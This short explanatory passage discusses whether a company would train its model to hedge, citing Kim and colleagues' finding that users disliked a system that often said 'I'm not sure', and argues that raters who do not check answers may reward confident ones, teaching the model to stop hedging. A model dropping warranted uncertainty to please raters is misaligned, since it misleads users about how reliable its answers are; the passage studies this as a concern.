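A company that trained its model this way might lose some users, since people in Kim and colleagues' experiment were less willing to use a system that often said "I'm not sure". That system hedged at random, and people might mind less if they found that the hedged answers were wrong more often. But they would have to check the answers to find this out. Human raters who don't check may prefer the more confident answer, and training on their ratings would then teach the model to stop hedging.
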